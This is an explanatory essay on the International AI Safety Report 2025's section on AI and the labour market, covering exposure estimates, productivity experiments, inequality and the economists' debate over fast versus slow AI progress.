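# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on jobs, wages and inequality

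## What the report says about jobs and how its argument is built

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what harm it might cause and how people might limit that harm. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or 2025 Report for short, was published on 29 January 2025 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. A short section of the 2025 Report, 2.3.1, covers whether people will lose their jobs to AI, how AI will affect wages, and how its gains will be divided.

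The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit, the countries present agreed to support an independent international report, and Britain as host commissioned Bengio to produce it. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) required these reports to synthesise existing scientific literature, so the labour section has no data or economic model of its own.

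Ninety-six experts contributed to the report, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, but according to the UK government's official publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor governments influenced the content. The report recommends no policies. A disclaimer at the front states that the text does not represent the views of Bengio or of any single contributor or government, so it is best read as what a large and divided group was willing to publish.

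### Terms

General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, can perform a wide variety of tasks, including writing, programming and translating. The 2025 Report mostly leaves aside "narrow" AI, such as software that only plays chess or only ranks search results. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and carries out multi-step work with little or no human oversight.

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and most of their vocabulary follows from that:

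- Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up. From a high exposure figure alone, nobody can tell whether the worker gains or loses.
- Automation is the use of technology to do a task with less human work or none.
- Augmentation is the use of technology to make a worker more productive at a task the worker still does. A translator who corrects machine drafts and finishes twice as many documents is a case of it. If the client sends the documents straight to the machine, that is automation.
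- Displacement is involuntary job loss because an employer has automated the worker's tasks.
- Adoption is the actual use of AI by workers and firms, as distinct from what AI is able to do.
- The labour share is the part of all income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines.

The term "systemic risks" can also mislead. Section 2.3.1 appears under that heading, alongside market concentration, environmental damage and privacy. The report uses the term for broad risks to society from the deployment of AI, beyond what any individual model can do. The EU's AI Act uses it to refer to particular general-purpose models with a high impact on society, which regulators identify by criteria such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. If thousands of firms cut staff after buying ordinary chatbots, that would be a systemic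 risk in the report's sense even if no model met the EU criteria.

### From today's AI to a much more capable one

The International AI Safety Report 2025 begins its argument by distinguishing general-purpose AI from earlier labour-saving technology, which mostly took over physical work or routine computing. General-purpose AI applies to complex cognitive tasks, such as research, writing and programming, in many sectors at once. The report cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that current systems could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, where "affect" includes help as well as harm.

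The International AI Safety Report 2025 then makes two separate claims. The first is that AI as it was in 2024 will probably change many jobs, create some and eliminate others, and that the net effect on employment and wages will vary between countries, between sectors and even between workers in the same job. The report does not say whether the overall effect will be positive or negative.

The other claim is conditional. If general-purpose AI comes to outperform people on many complex tasks, the effects on the labour market "would likely be profound". Some workers would benefit, while many others would probably lose jobs or pay. "Likely" describes the effects once such AI exists, so quoting the sentence without its condition turns it into a forecast that isn't in the report.

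The International AI Safety Report 2025 says the size of the effects depends on how quickly AI capabilities improve, how widely businesses adopt AI, and how demand for human labour changes as AI raises productivity.

The labour section's discussion of capabilities draws on an earlier chapter of the 2025 Report, where the experts consider slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress and find some support for each. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train their leading models about fourfold a year. If that trend continued, the largest models of late 2026 would take roughly 100 times as much computing power to train as the largest of 2023. The experts disagreed about whether such growth would fix the main weakness of AI systems at the time, their unreliability on long tasks.

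Firms want productivity gains from AI, and its price was falling quickly: generating a million words at a fixed level of quality went from about $25 in 2022 to almost $1 in 2023. But adoption could still be slow, because firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which has taken decades in the past. One study found that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision could in principle take over. Regulation, doubts about reliability and a preference for human-made goods could slow adoption further. By some measures, early evidence suggested that firms and people were adopting AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet, although US firms in the information sector were far ahead of those in construction or farming.

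Demand is the least intuitive factor. The report says that the effect on wages in a sector depends largely on how much extra demand appears when costs fall. In an invented example, ten translators at an agency each finish ten documents a week, 100 in all. With AI each finishes twenty, and the agency cuts its prices. If customers now order 200 documents a week, the agency still needs ten translators. If they order 300, it needs fifteen. If they order only 120, it needs six, and four people lose their jobs, although the technology is the same in all three cases.

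The International AI Safety Report 2025 lists three ways in which AI can raise wages. AI can make workers more productive where there is demand for more of their work, it can grow the whole economy and so increase demand for tasks that haven't been automated, and it can create new tasks and occupations. But AI also increases the supply of certain skills, so people who sell those skills may earn less or lose their jobs. According to the executive summary, many economists expect new jobs and demand in non-automated sectors to offset job losses partly or even completely.

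That offset works only as long as there remain enough tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Some researchers think that beyond a certain level of AI capability, automation could lower average wages or employment, and might even leave little work available. The report calls this view controversial. It also notes that automation has historically tended to raise average wages in the long run, without a large, lasting fall in employment.

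### Decades or a single decade

According to the report, AI's effects on workers depend partly on how quickly it improves. If it improves gradually over several decades, wages are more likely to change incrementally, and workers and governments have time to adjust. If its reliability and autonomy improve quickly, the result could be more harmful disruption within a decade, including sudden wage declines and involuntary job changes.

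Speed matters because displacement harms particular people, even when total employment recovers. The report cites studies of earlier layoffs in which workers who had found new jobs still earned 5% to 30% less, for as long as 20 years. It also cites research linking job loss to a 50–100% rise in the risk of death within the following year. None of this evidence is about job losses caused by AI, so it supports the claim that displacement is harmful but doesn't show how much displacement AI will cause.

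The report devotes a paragraph to AI agents because they could change its argument about both what AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it. When a chatbot drafts a letter or a piece of code, a person still checks it, corrects it and decides what to do next, and this work is much of the reason the person still has a job. An agent that can link many such steps might automate the whole workflow, including the supervision. Removing the supervisor also makes the work cheaper, which gives competing firms a reason to adopt agents sooner and leaves policymakers less time to respond.

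In 2024 this was mostly a concern about the future, because agents could manage tasks of low to medium complexity but tended to fail when a task had many steps. In one set of experiments on AI research engineering, they did better than human experts when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight. But the best system's success rate on one benchmark of real software problems rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024.

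The International AI Safety Report 2025 attaches no probability to the gradual path or to the rapid one. It reports that some economists think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years, while others do not think a step-change is imminent. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will progress, how much labour it could automate, and how quickly that would happen. This is a fair description of the dispute, but it makes the section hard to test, because both a few years of stable employment and a sharp fall would be compatible with it. Later data can test the separate steps: whether capabilities rose, whether firms adopted AI, and what happened to demand for the workers concerned.

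### Evidence gaps and policy problems

The report acknowledges that its evidence was limited. It cites no known comprehensive studies of AI's long-term effects on employment and wages, and data on adoption came largely from the United States. There was too little information about new jobs to guide retraining programmes, and limited evidence that retraining works at all, especially if AI keeps changing which skills employers want. The report describes the lack of evidence about which measures protect workers during a technological transition as the most serious gap for policymakers.

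Some of these gaps should shrink with time, since the technology was new. Another will be harder to close because researchers struggle to separate the effect of AI from other influences on the labour market. Lessons from earlier technologies may also not apply to AI.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 identifies the central difficulty for governments as protecting workers from falling wages and job loss without giving up innovation that could raise productivity. Policy has to be flexible because the effects are uncertain, but firms and workers need some certainty before they invest in equipment or training. Countries would also have to coordinate to keep the gap between rich and poor economies from widening. The report proposes no measures, but it suggests tracking adoption rates by sector, changes in the distribution of wages, new job categories, and shifts in the skills employers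 ask for.

### What changed after the interim report

Bengio's group had covered much of the same ground eight months earlier, with 75 experts, in its interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The interim report already included the IMF estimates of 60% and 40% and the expectation that new jobs might offset losses. It discusses what economists call frictions in more detail than the 2025 Report does. Workers need time to retrain, they cannot always move, and their skills may not match the vacancies, so unemployment can rise even when total demand for labour is unchanged. The 2025 Report adds the explicit list of three factors, the discussion of agents, the evidence on harm to displaced workers and the newer adoption figures.

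The two texts also describe opinion among economists differently. The interim report said that "many" economists expected modest macroeconomic effects over the next decade and "some" expected substantial ones within five to ten years. It called scenarios of a dramatic fall in demand for labour "relatively fringe". The full edition drops the fringe remark, and its corresponding sentence contrasts "some" economists with "others". The word "controversial" indicates that people disagree but gives much less information about how many hold each view.

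Several contributors to the report had also taken part in the dispute it summarises. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work the report cites for the view that no step-change is imminent, was a senior adviser to the full edition but is not on the interim edition's list of contributors. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the IMF's research department advised on both editions. Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who co-wrote a central study of exposure to language models, joined the writing group for the full edition. Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, who co-wrote a review of the arguments that AI automation could bring explosive economic growth, was in the writing group for both. Anton Korinek, the economist whose papers provide most of the support for the rapid scenario, was not a listed contributor. The lists do not show who drafted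 which section, so no particular sentence can be attributed to any one contributor.

Writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a chair's note about them at the front. The model had done markedly better than any predecessor on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, including one on which Bengio had until recently thought such a result out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and listed potential labour-market impacts among the issues to which the results were relevant. The note mainly concerns the first of the three factors. No information about how o3 performed in real-world work was public yet, and section 2.3.1 does not discuss the model.

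## The evidence on exposed jobs, wages and inequality

Most of the numbers in the labour section of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* measure either how much of people's work AI could do or how much faster people work with it. They don't measure employment or pay. Estimating those effects requires assumptions about what employers do with the time they save and whether customers want more of the product, and there is much less evidence on these questions.

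### What it means for a job to be exposed

The estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones comes from *Gen-AI*, a 2024 discussion note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues on the IMF staff. The figure for low-income countries was 26%. The economists started from an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It compares ten applications of AI with 52 human abilities, and weights each ability by its importance and complexity in a given occupation. The IMF economists called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median, then used employment data from the UN's International Labour Organization to count how many people hold such jobs.

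Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all occupations count as highly exposed, however capable AI is. The 60% figure therefore shows that workers in rich countries cluster in the more exposed half of occupations, but it doesn't measure how much of their work AI could do. Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that the scores are only relative. Bengio's group went further, writing that 60% of current jobs "could be affected by today's general-purpose AI systems", even though the underlying index is older than ChatGPT.

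The IMF team then used a second score, from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), to separate jobs that AI may complement from jobs it may replace. This score reflects the skills an occupation requires and the setting in which people work, including how serious a mistake would be. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed because AI handles text well. But few societies would let an unsupervised machine decide a court case, so AI is more likely to help judges than replace them, while clerks have much less protection.

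| Share of employment | Highly exposed, AI more likely to complement | Highly exposed, AI more likely to replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% |

The 33% figure is the better starting point for identifying jobs at risk, but it isn't a forecast of job losses. The calculation holds the size of each sector and the tasks in each occupation fixed, and leaves out the cost and speed of adoption. The other 27% of jobs aren't safe either. A lawyer who cannot use AI may lose out to one who can. These jobs' protection also depends on what people will let AI do, which may change as AI makes fewer mistakes.

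*GPTs Are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, instead measures exposure by whether a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. This avoids the problem with the median, but it still relies on people's judgements about tasks rather than observation of people at work. In the version that the 2025 Report reproduces, exposure peaks in US occupations that pay about $90,000 a year and is much lower for low and middle earners.

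Women's jobs look more vulnerable than men's. Bengio's group cites a 2023 ILO study by Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond, which found that the share of jobs at risk of automation worldwide was twice as high for women as for men. Clerical work, which employs many women, explains much of the gap. The ILO's 2025 revision put 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's in its highest exposure category, so the ratio was still about two to one. These percentages are far below the IMF's because the category is much narrower. The IMF economists also found women more exposed in most of the countries they examined, but women's exposed jobs were split about equally between the two columns above, so women face more opportunity as well as more risk.

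### How much faster people work

Researchers have run experiments on AI's effect on productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. The company introduced it in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, with the largest gains among novices and almost none among the most experienced.

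The other figure the 2025 Report highlights is much larger. Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 55.8% less time. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The gap between the two studies is wider than the percentages suggest because they use different units. Taking 55.8% less time means that a programmer could finish about 126% more such tasks in an hour.

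Few programmers spend the whole week on tasks like that one. If such work fills a third of the week and AI cuts the time it takes by 55.8%, the programmer saves about 19% of working time and can produce about 23% more. This is probably one reason why gains are smaller outside the laboratory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments, with outliers in both directions.

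One of those outliers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with sixteen developers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

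That result is now out of date, but nobody has a good replacement for it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% increase) and 4% for the newcomers (from a 15% saving to a 9% increase). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

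The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The trial therefore missed many cases in which AI helps most, and METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound. Cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

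Asking people directly is easier but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median answers implied that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The most recent experiment, a pilot from November described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This supports the 2025 Report's assumption that better models make workers more productive. So does an earlier study it cites, in which people completed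 certain translation tasks 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. But METR's pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure the total gain from using AI.

Faster workers don't necessarily make a firm more productive. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them late or never. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more updates for review. Yet the number of completed pieces of software didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code piled up at review, where colleagues took longer and sent more of it back. Total employment at these firms didn't change measurably either,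 and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

### The withdrawn study of scientific discovery

One productivity study cited in the 2025 Report has since been discredited. Reference 713, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described large gains in discoveries and patents after a company gave its materials scientists an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for it to be withdrawn.

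The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites the paper in one sentence, as evidence that narrow AI had already had large effects on scientific discovery, which general-purpose AI might amplify. Without the paper, the suggestion that AI is "poised to drive gains in science and R&D" rests mostly on exposure scores for research jobs. The labour section's claims about employment, wages and inequality do not use the paper.

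### When higher productivity costs jobs

The translation agency described earlier could grow or shrink, depending on how much more its customers ordered. Suppose an agency employs ten copywriters and each becomes 25% more productive. If demand rises by 10%, the agency needs 10 × 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 8.8 copywriters. If demand rises by 40%, it needs 10 × 1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2. Employment stays at ten only if demand also grows by 25%.

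Customers may buy more if the price falls. If wages are the agency's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price drops by 20%, and orders have to rise by 25%. That seems plausible for online advertisements, which a client can always use more of, but less so for annual reports, since a company needs one a year.

The effect on workers also depends on which part of the job AI takes over, which a single exposure score doesn't show. Research cited in the 2026 Report suggests that when technology automates the expert tasks in a job, more people can do it, so employment grows and wages fall. When it automates the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages rise and employment falls.

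Firms' survey answers are consistent with the idea that AI can replace tasks without eliminating jobs. In a US survey cited in the 2025 Report, 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% said it had changed employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

The 2025 Report's most direct evidence of harm is about freelancers. In a 2023 paper, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared writers on the online marketplace Upwork with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The 2025 Report describes the first result as a 2% drop in writing jobs "posted", but the paper counts the jobs that freelancers obtained. That number could fall because more people were competing for the same work, even if clients wanted as much writing as before.

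Both effects are small, and they cover only the first few months of a much weaker ChatGPT than today's. Freelance markets also adjust unusually fast, since a client can stop ordering without dismissing anyone, so they are useful as an early warning but a poor guide to what happens to employees. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found no sign that a strong record protected freelancers, which weakens the hope that only mediocre work is at risk. Later research in the 2026 Report found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation, alongside a 24% rise for machine-learning programming. Many economists expect this kind of offset, although few translators can become machine-learning programmers.

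### Inequality between workers

High earners do more of the work that AI can speed up, so AI could widen the gap between well-paid and badly paid occupations. Within an occupation, experiments suggest that AI could narrow the gap, because novices often gain most. Both effects can occur together, so a junior lawyer might catch up with a senior colleague while both pull further ahead of a cleaner. The novices' gains may also depend on keeping access to the tool. In one study that the 2025 Report cites, people who used ChatGPT for unfamiliar work mostly did not retain the skills once they lost access.

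Cazzaniga and colleagues found that jobs AI might replace are spread fairly evenly from low to high incomes, while jobs it might complement are more common near the top. Earlier automation hurt middle-income workers most. According to one estimate in the 2025 Report, the falling relative wages of workers who did routine tasks in heavily automated industries explain 50–70% of the growth in US wage inequality over four decades.

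Bengio's group cites an IMF simulation in which AI widens the wage gap between high-paid and low-paid occupations in rich countries by 10% within ten years. This simplifies the simulation in *Gen-AI*. The IMF economists fitted their model to the United Kingdom alone, assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential, and compared the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted. The note's text gives no 10% figure for wage inequality, so the number may come from one of its charts.

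The direction of the effect isn't fixed either. The IMF team ran three scenarios:

- If AI complements workers only weakly, it displaces enough work at the top for inequality in labour income to fall.
- If it complements them strongly, labour-income inequality rises. The total income of low earners falls by 2%, while that of top earners grows by almost 8%.
- If strong complementarity comes with a large rise in productivity, everyone gains, from 2% at the bottom to almost 14% at the top, and labour-income inequality still rises.

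Wealth inequality increases in all three, because returns on capital rise and high earners own most of the capital. The simulation is better evidence for the increase in wealth inequality than for any particular change in wages.

### Inequality between countries

Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, which protects them from some disruption but also leaves them less to gain. They also tend to have weaker digital infrastructure and fewer workers with digital skills. The 2026 Report cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

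Countries that sell services abroad face a more specific danger. If a British company can answer its customers with AI, it has less reason to pay for a call centre in the Philippines. The 2025 Report identifies customer service, copywriting and online gig work as especially vulnerable. These countries could lose a route to development that others have already used, and investment might shift to rich countries, where the most advanced AI is.

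AI could also have the opposite effect, by helping a skilled worker in Kenya compete for remote jobs with better-paid people in Europe, or by providing medical advice where doctors are scarce. The evidence for either outcome comes mostly from models and arguments, because few of the experiments took place in poor countries.

### The cost of losing a job

The strongest evidence in the labour section is about what happens to people after they lose their jobs, and most of it is decades old. The estimate that their wages are 5–30% lower for up to 20 years comes from US studies, several of which followed workers who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving employees in Pennsylvania, where heavy industry was shrinking. Till von Wachter, Jae Song and Joyce Manchester examined mass layoffs during the 1982 recession, using earnings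 records from 1974 to 2004.

The mortality figures also come from the 1970s and 1980s. Sullivan and von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania and found that the risk of death rose by 50–100% in the first year after job loss and was still 10–15% higher each year two decades later. The underlying risk is small for most people of working age. The 2025 Report also cites research linking job loss to depression, suicide, alcohol-related disease and worse school results for the workers' children.

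An office worker who loses a job to AI may fare better than a Pennsylvania steelworker did in 1982. Younger workers have less seniority to lose, and it is usually easier to find another job when the economy is growing. But if AI makes a skill less valuable to every employer, changing firms won't help much. Cazzaniga and colleagues cite research that attributes 45% of the earnings people lose after unemployment to technological change, mainly because workers without the new skills move to lower-paying jobs that still use their old ones.

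## Why economists disagree about faster and slower AI progress

The 2025 Report bases its rapid scenario mainly on a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu for the opposing view. The economists were studying different questions. Acemoglu estimates how much AI roughly like that of 2023 could add to productivity in a decade. Korinek and Suh work out what would happen to wages if AI kept improving, in some scenarios until it could do everything people do.

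### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu starts from a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. He measures the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation has three inputs:

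exposed share of tasks × share of those profitable to automate within ten years × average cost saving

20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The 20% comes from the exposure scores in *GPTs Are GPTs*, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu put the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average of the 14% gain in the customer-service study and the 40% cut in time taken in a writing experiment with ChatGPT. Since labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, the saving in total cost is about 14.4%.

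A gain of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brings his ten-year estimate below 0.53%.

Doubling any one input doubles the result. If firms could profitably automate 46% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, productivity would rise by 1.3% over the decade. Doubling all three inputs gives 5.3%, or about half a percentage point a year. Other economists have used real data to change the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) put newer inputs into Acemoglu's framework and estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also started from the exposure scores in *GPTs Are GPTs*, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. So the same arithmetic can produce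 a larger effect. Acemoglu's result is small because his inputs, which describe early AI systems, are small.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Faster scientific research is the obvious candidate. Acemoglu's defence is that he doesn't expect AI-driven discoveries to change the economy within the paper's ten-year horizon. This is a good answer for new drugs, which need years of trials, but a weaker one for AI research, because a better model can reach its users on the day of its release and change all three inputs at once.

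The paper is also mostly about productivity, so particular workers can take little reassurance from it. Multiplying its first two inputs gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and people whose jobs consist mainly of those tasks could do badly even if the national figures barely changed.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet ranks near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, although people find it easy. A threshold separates the tasks machines can do from those that still need a person, and it rises exponentially as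 computing improves.

Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Automation can therefore raise wages, because the tasks that machines cannot do become the bottleneck and the people who do them become more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into those remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines for the automated tasks helps workers by making labor scarcer relative to capital. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

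People earn more than an equivalent amount of capital as long as the automated share of tasks stays below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. This threshold is one half when the amounts are equal, and 10/11, or about 91%, when there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one version of the second case, where the capital stock is fixed, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. A long period of rising wages is not evidence against a later collapse, at least in this model.

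If there are always harder tasks for people to move to, the outcome depends on speed. Suppose the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations:

- At 1% a year, wages grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.
- Up to 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
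- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but each increase in speed slows them down.
- Above 18%, automation outruns investment, and wages fall to what capital earns and stay there.

These thresholds depend on the values chosen for saving, depreciation and productivity, so they aren't speed limits for the real economy.

Human tasks may instead have a maximum complexity, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests. If so, automation eventually reaches every task, and production no longer depends on people for any of them. No employer then has to pay a worker more than a machine would cost to do the same work, and no amount of saving or investment changes this.

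| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | There are always harder tasks, and automation is slow | They rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
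| Bout of automation | A rapid wave, then a long tail of harder tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though the economy ends up growing by 18% a year and society as a whole becomes very rich. In the fourth scenario, which may be the most relevant to policy, AI never becomes able to do everything, but workers still go through several very bad years.

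Korinek and Suh's 5 and 20 years are assumptions, taken from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in May 2023. Their paper therefore shows what would follow from AGI within a decade, but gives no independent reason to expect it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s. It also cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecasts were 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labour. The review attributes the later date to the time needed for deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

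Economists who study earlier technologies tend to object that Korinek and Suh's model has a fixed list of tasks, whereas new work always appears. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old tasks, so if AI can do each of those tasks, it can do the new jobs too. For example, a prompt engineer decides what output is needed, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, and people did all of these things before chatbots existed.

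I would put it this way: the reply works at the limit, where AI really can do everything, and less well before it.

An AI that can do each small task may still fail to combine them reliably over a month of work. People may also want a human in some roles. Korinek and Suh extend the model to include these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. In this version, wages keep growing if there are enough such jobs, even when full automation is technically possible.

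### Whether firms automate what they can

In Korinek and Suh's model, firms can use capital to do a task as soon as a machine is able to do it. Acemoglu instead assumes that firms will leave 77% of exposed tasks unautomated for ten years because automating them would be unprofitable. This difference matters as much as any disagreement between them about AI itself.

Acemoglu's figure comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which the 2025 Report also cites on barriers to adoption. The paper gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained vision system could do the checking, but the bakery would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

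The researchers repeated this comparison for 414 visual tasks in US businesses. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a replacement would have to be, then estimated the cost of data, computing, engineering and maintenance over five years. Automation was worthwhile for tasks accounting for 23% of the wages paid for visual work. The 2025 Report describes this as 23% of tasks, which isn't quite the same. Svanberg and colleagues concluded that job losses from computer vision would be substantial but gradual, and smaller than the normal turnover of jobs.

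The 23% figure is an unreliable guide to general-purpose AI. The main calculation assumes that each firm pays for its own system, built for one task, whereas a chatbot's developer trains one model and sells it to millions of customers for thousands of tasks. If 1,000 identical bakeries shared an inspection system, it would replace about $14 million of labour a year, so there would be far more savings to set against its cost. Svanberg and colleagues identify shared services and falling costs as the two things that would speed up automation. Acemoglu multiplies by the 23%, so any increase in it raises his productivity estimate in proportion. The two papers, which the 2025 Report cites separately, are therefore not independent evidence for slow change.

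Their calculation also considers only systems good enough to replace the person at a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares full automation with partial automation, which may be cheaper when a task is complicated. For example, a system that helps a zoologist classify animals might have to tell 500 species apart. Partial automation could spread sooner, and its effect on jobs would depend on demand, as at the translation agency.

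Besides cost, the need to reorganise a business can also slow adoption. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced its switchboard operators, a case that the 2026 Report cites. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. Operators once made up more than half of its workforce, and the company had built much of its business around them. It had to adapt both its organisation and the machines to make them work together, and even then mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets at first.

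Even when a technology spreads slowly across a country, workers can lose their jobs suddenly. AT&T converted its exchanges city by city, and an operator's job could disappear as soon as the local exchange was converted. In a separate study, Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years later, operators in those cities were more likely than their peers to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Younger women entering the labour market mostly found other jobs.

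Economists who expect faster change think AI avoids much of this delay. It needs no new cables or exchanges, its price has fallen quickly, and an AI agent can use the software a firm already has. An agent might also do some of the reorganising, by connecting databases or rewriting old programs. These are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than telephone switching did. They are less persuasive where the delay comes from liability, regulation or managers who don't want to give up control.

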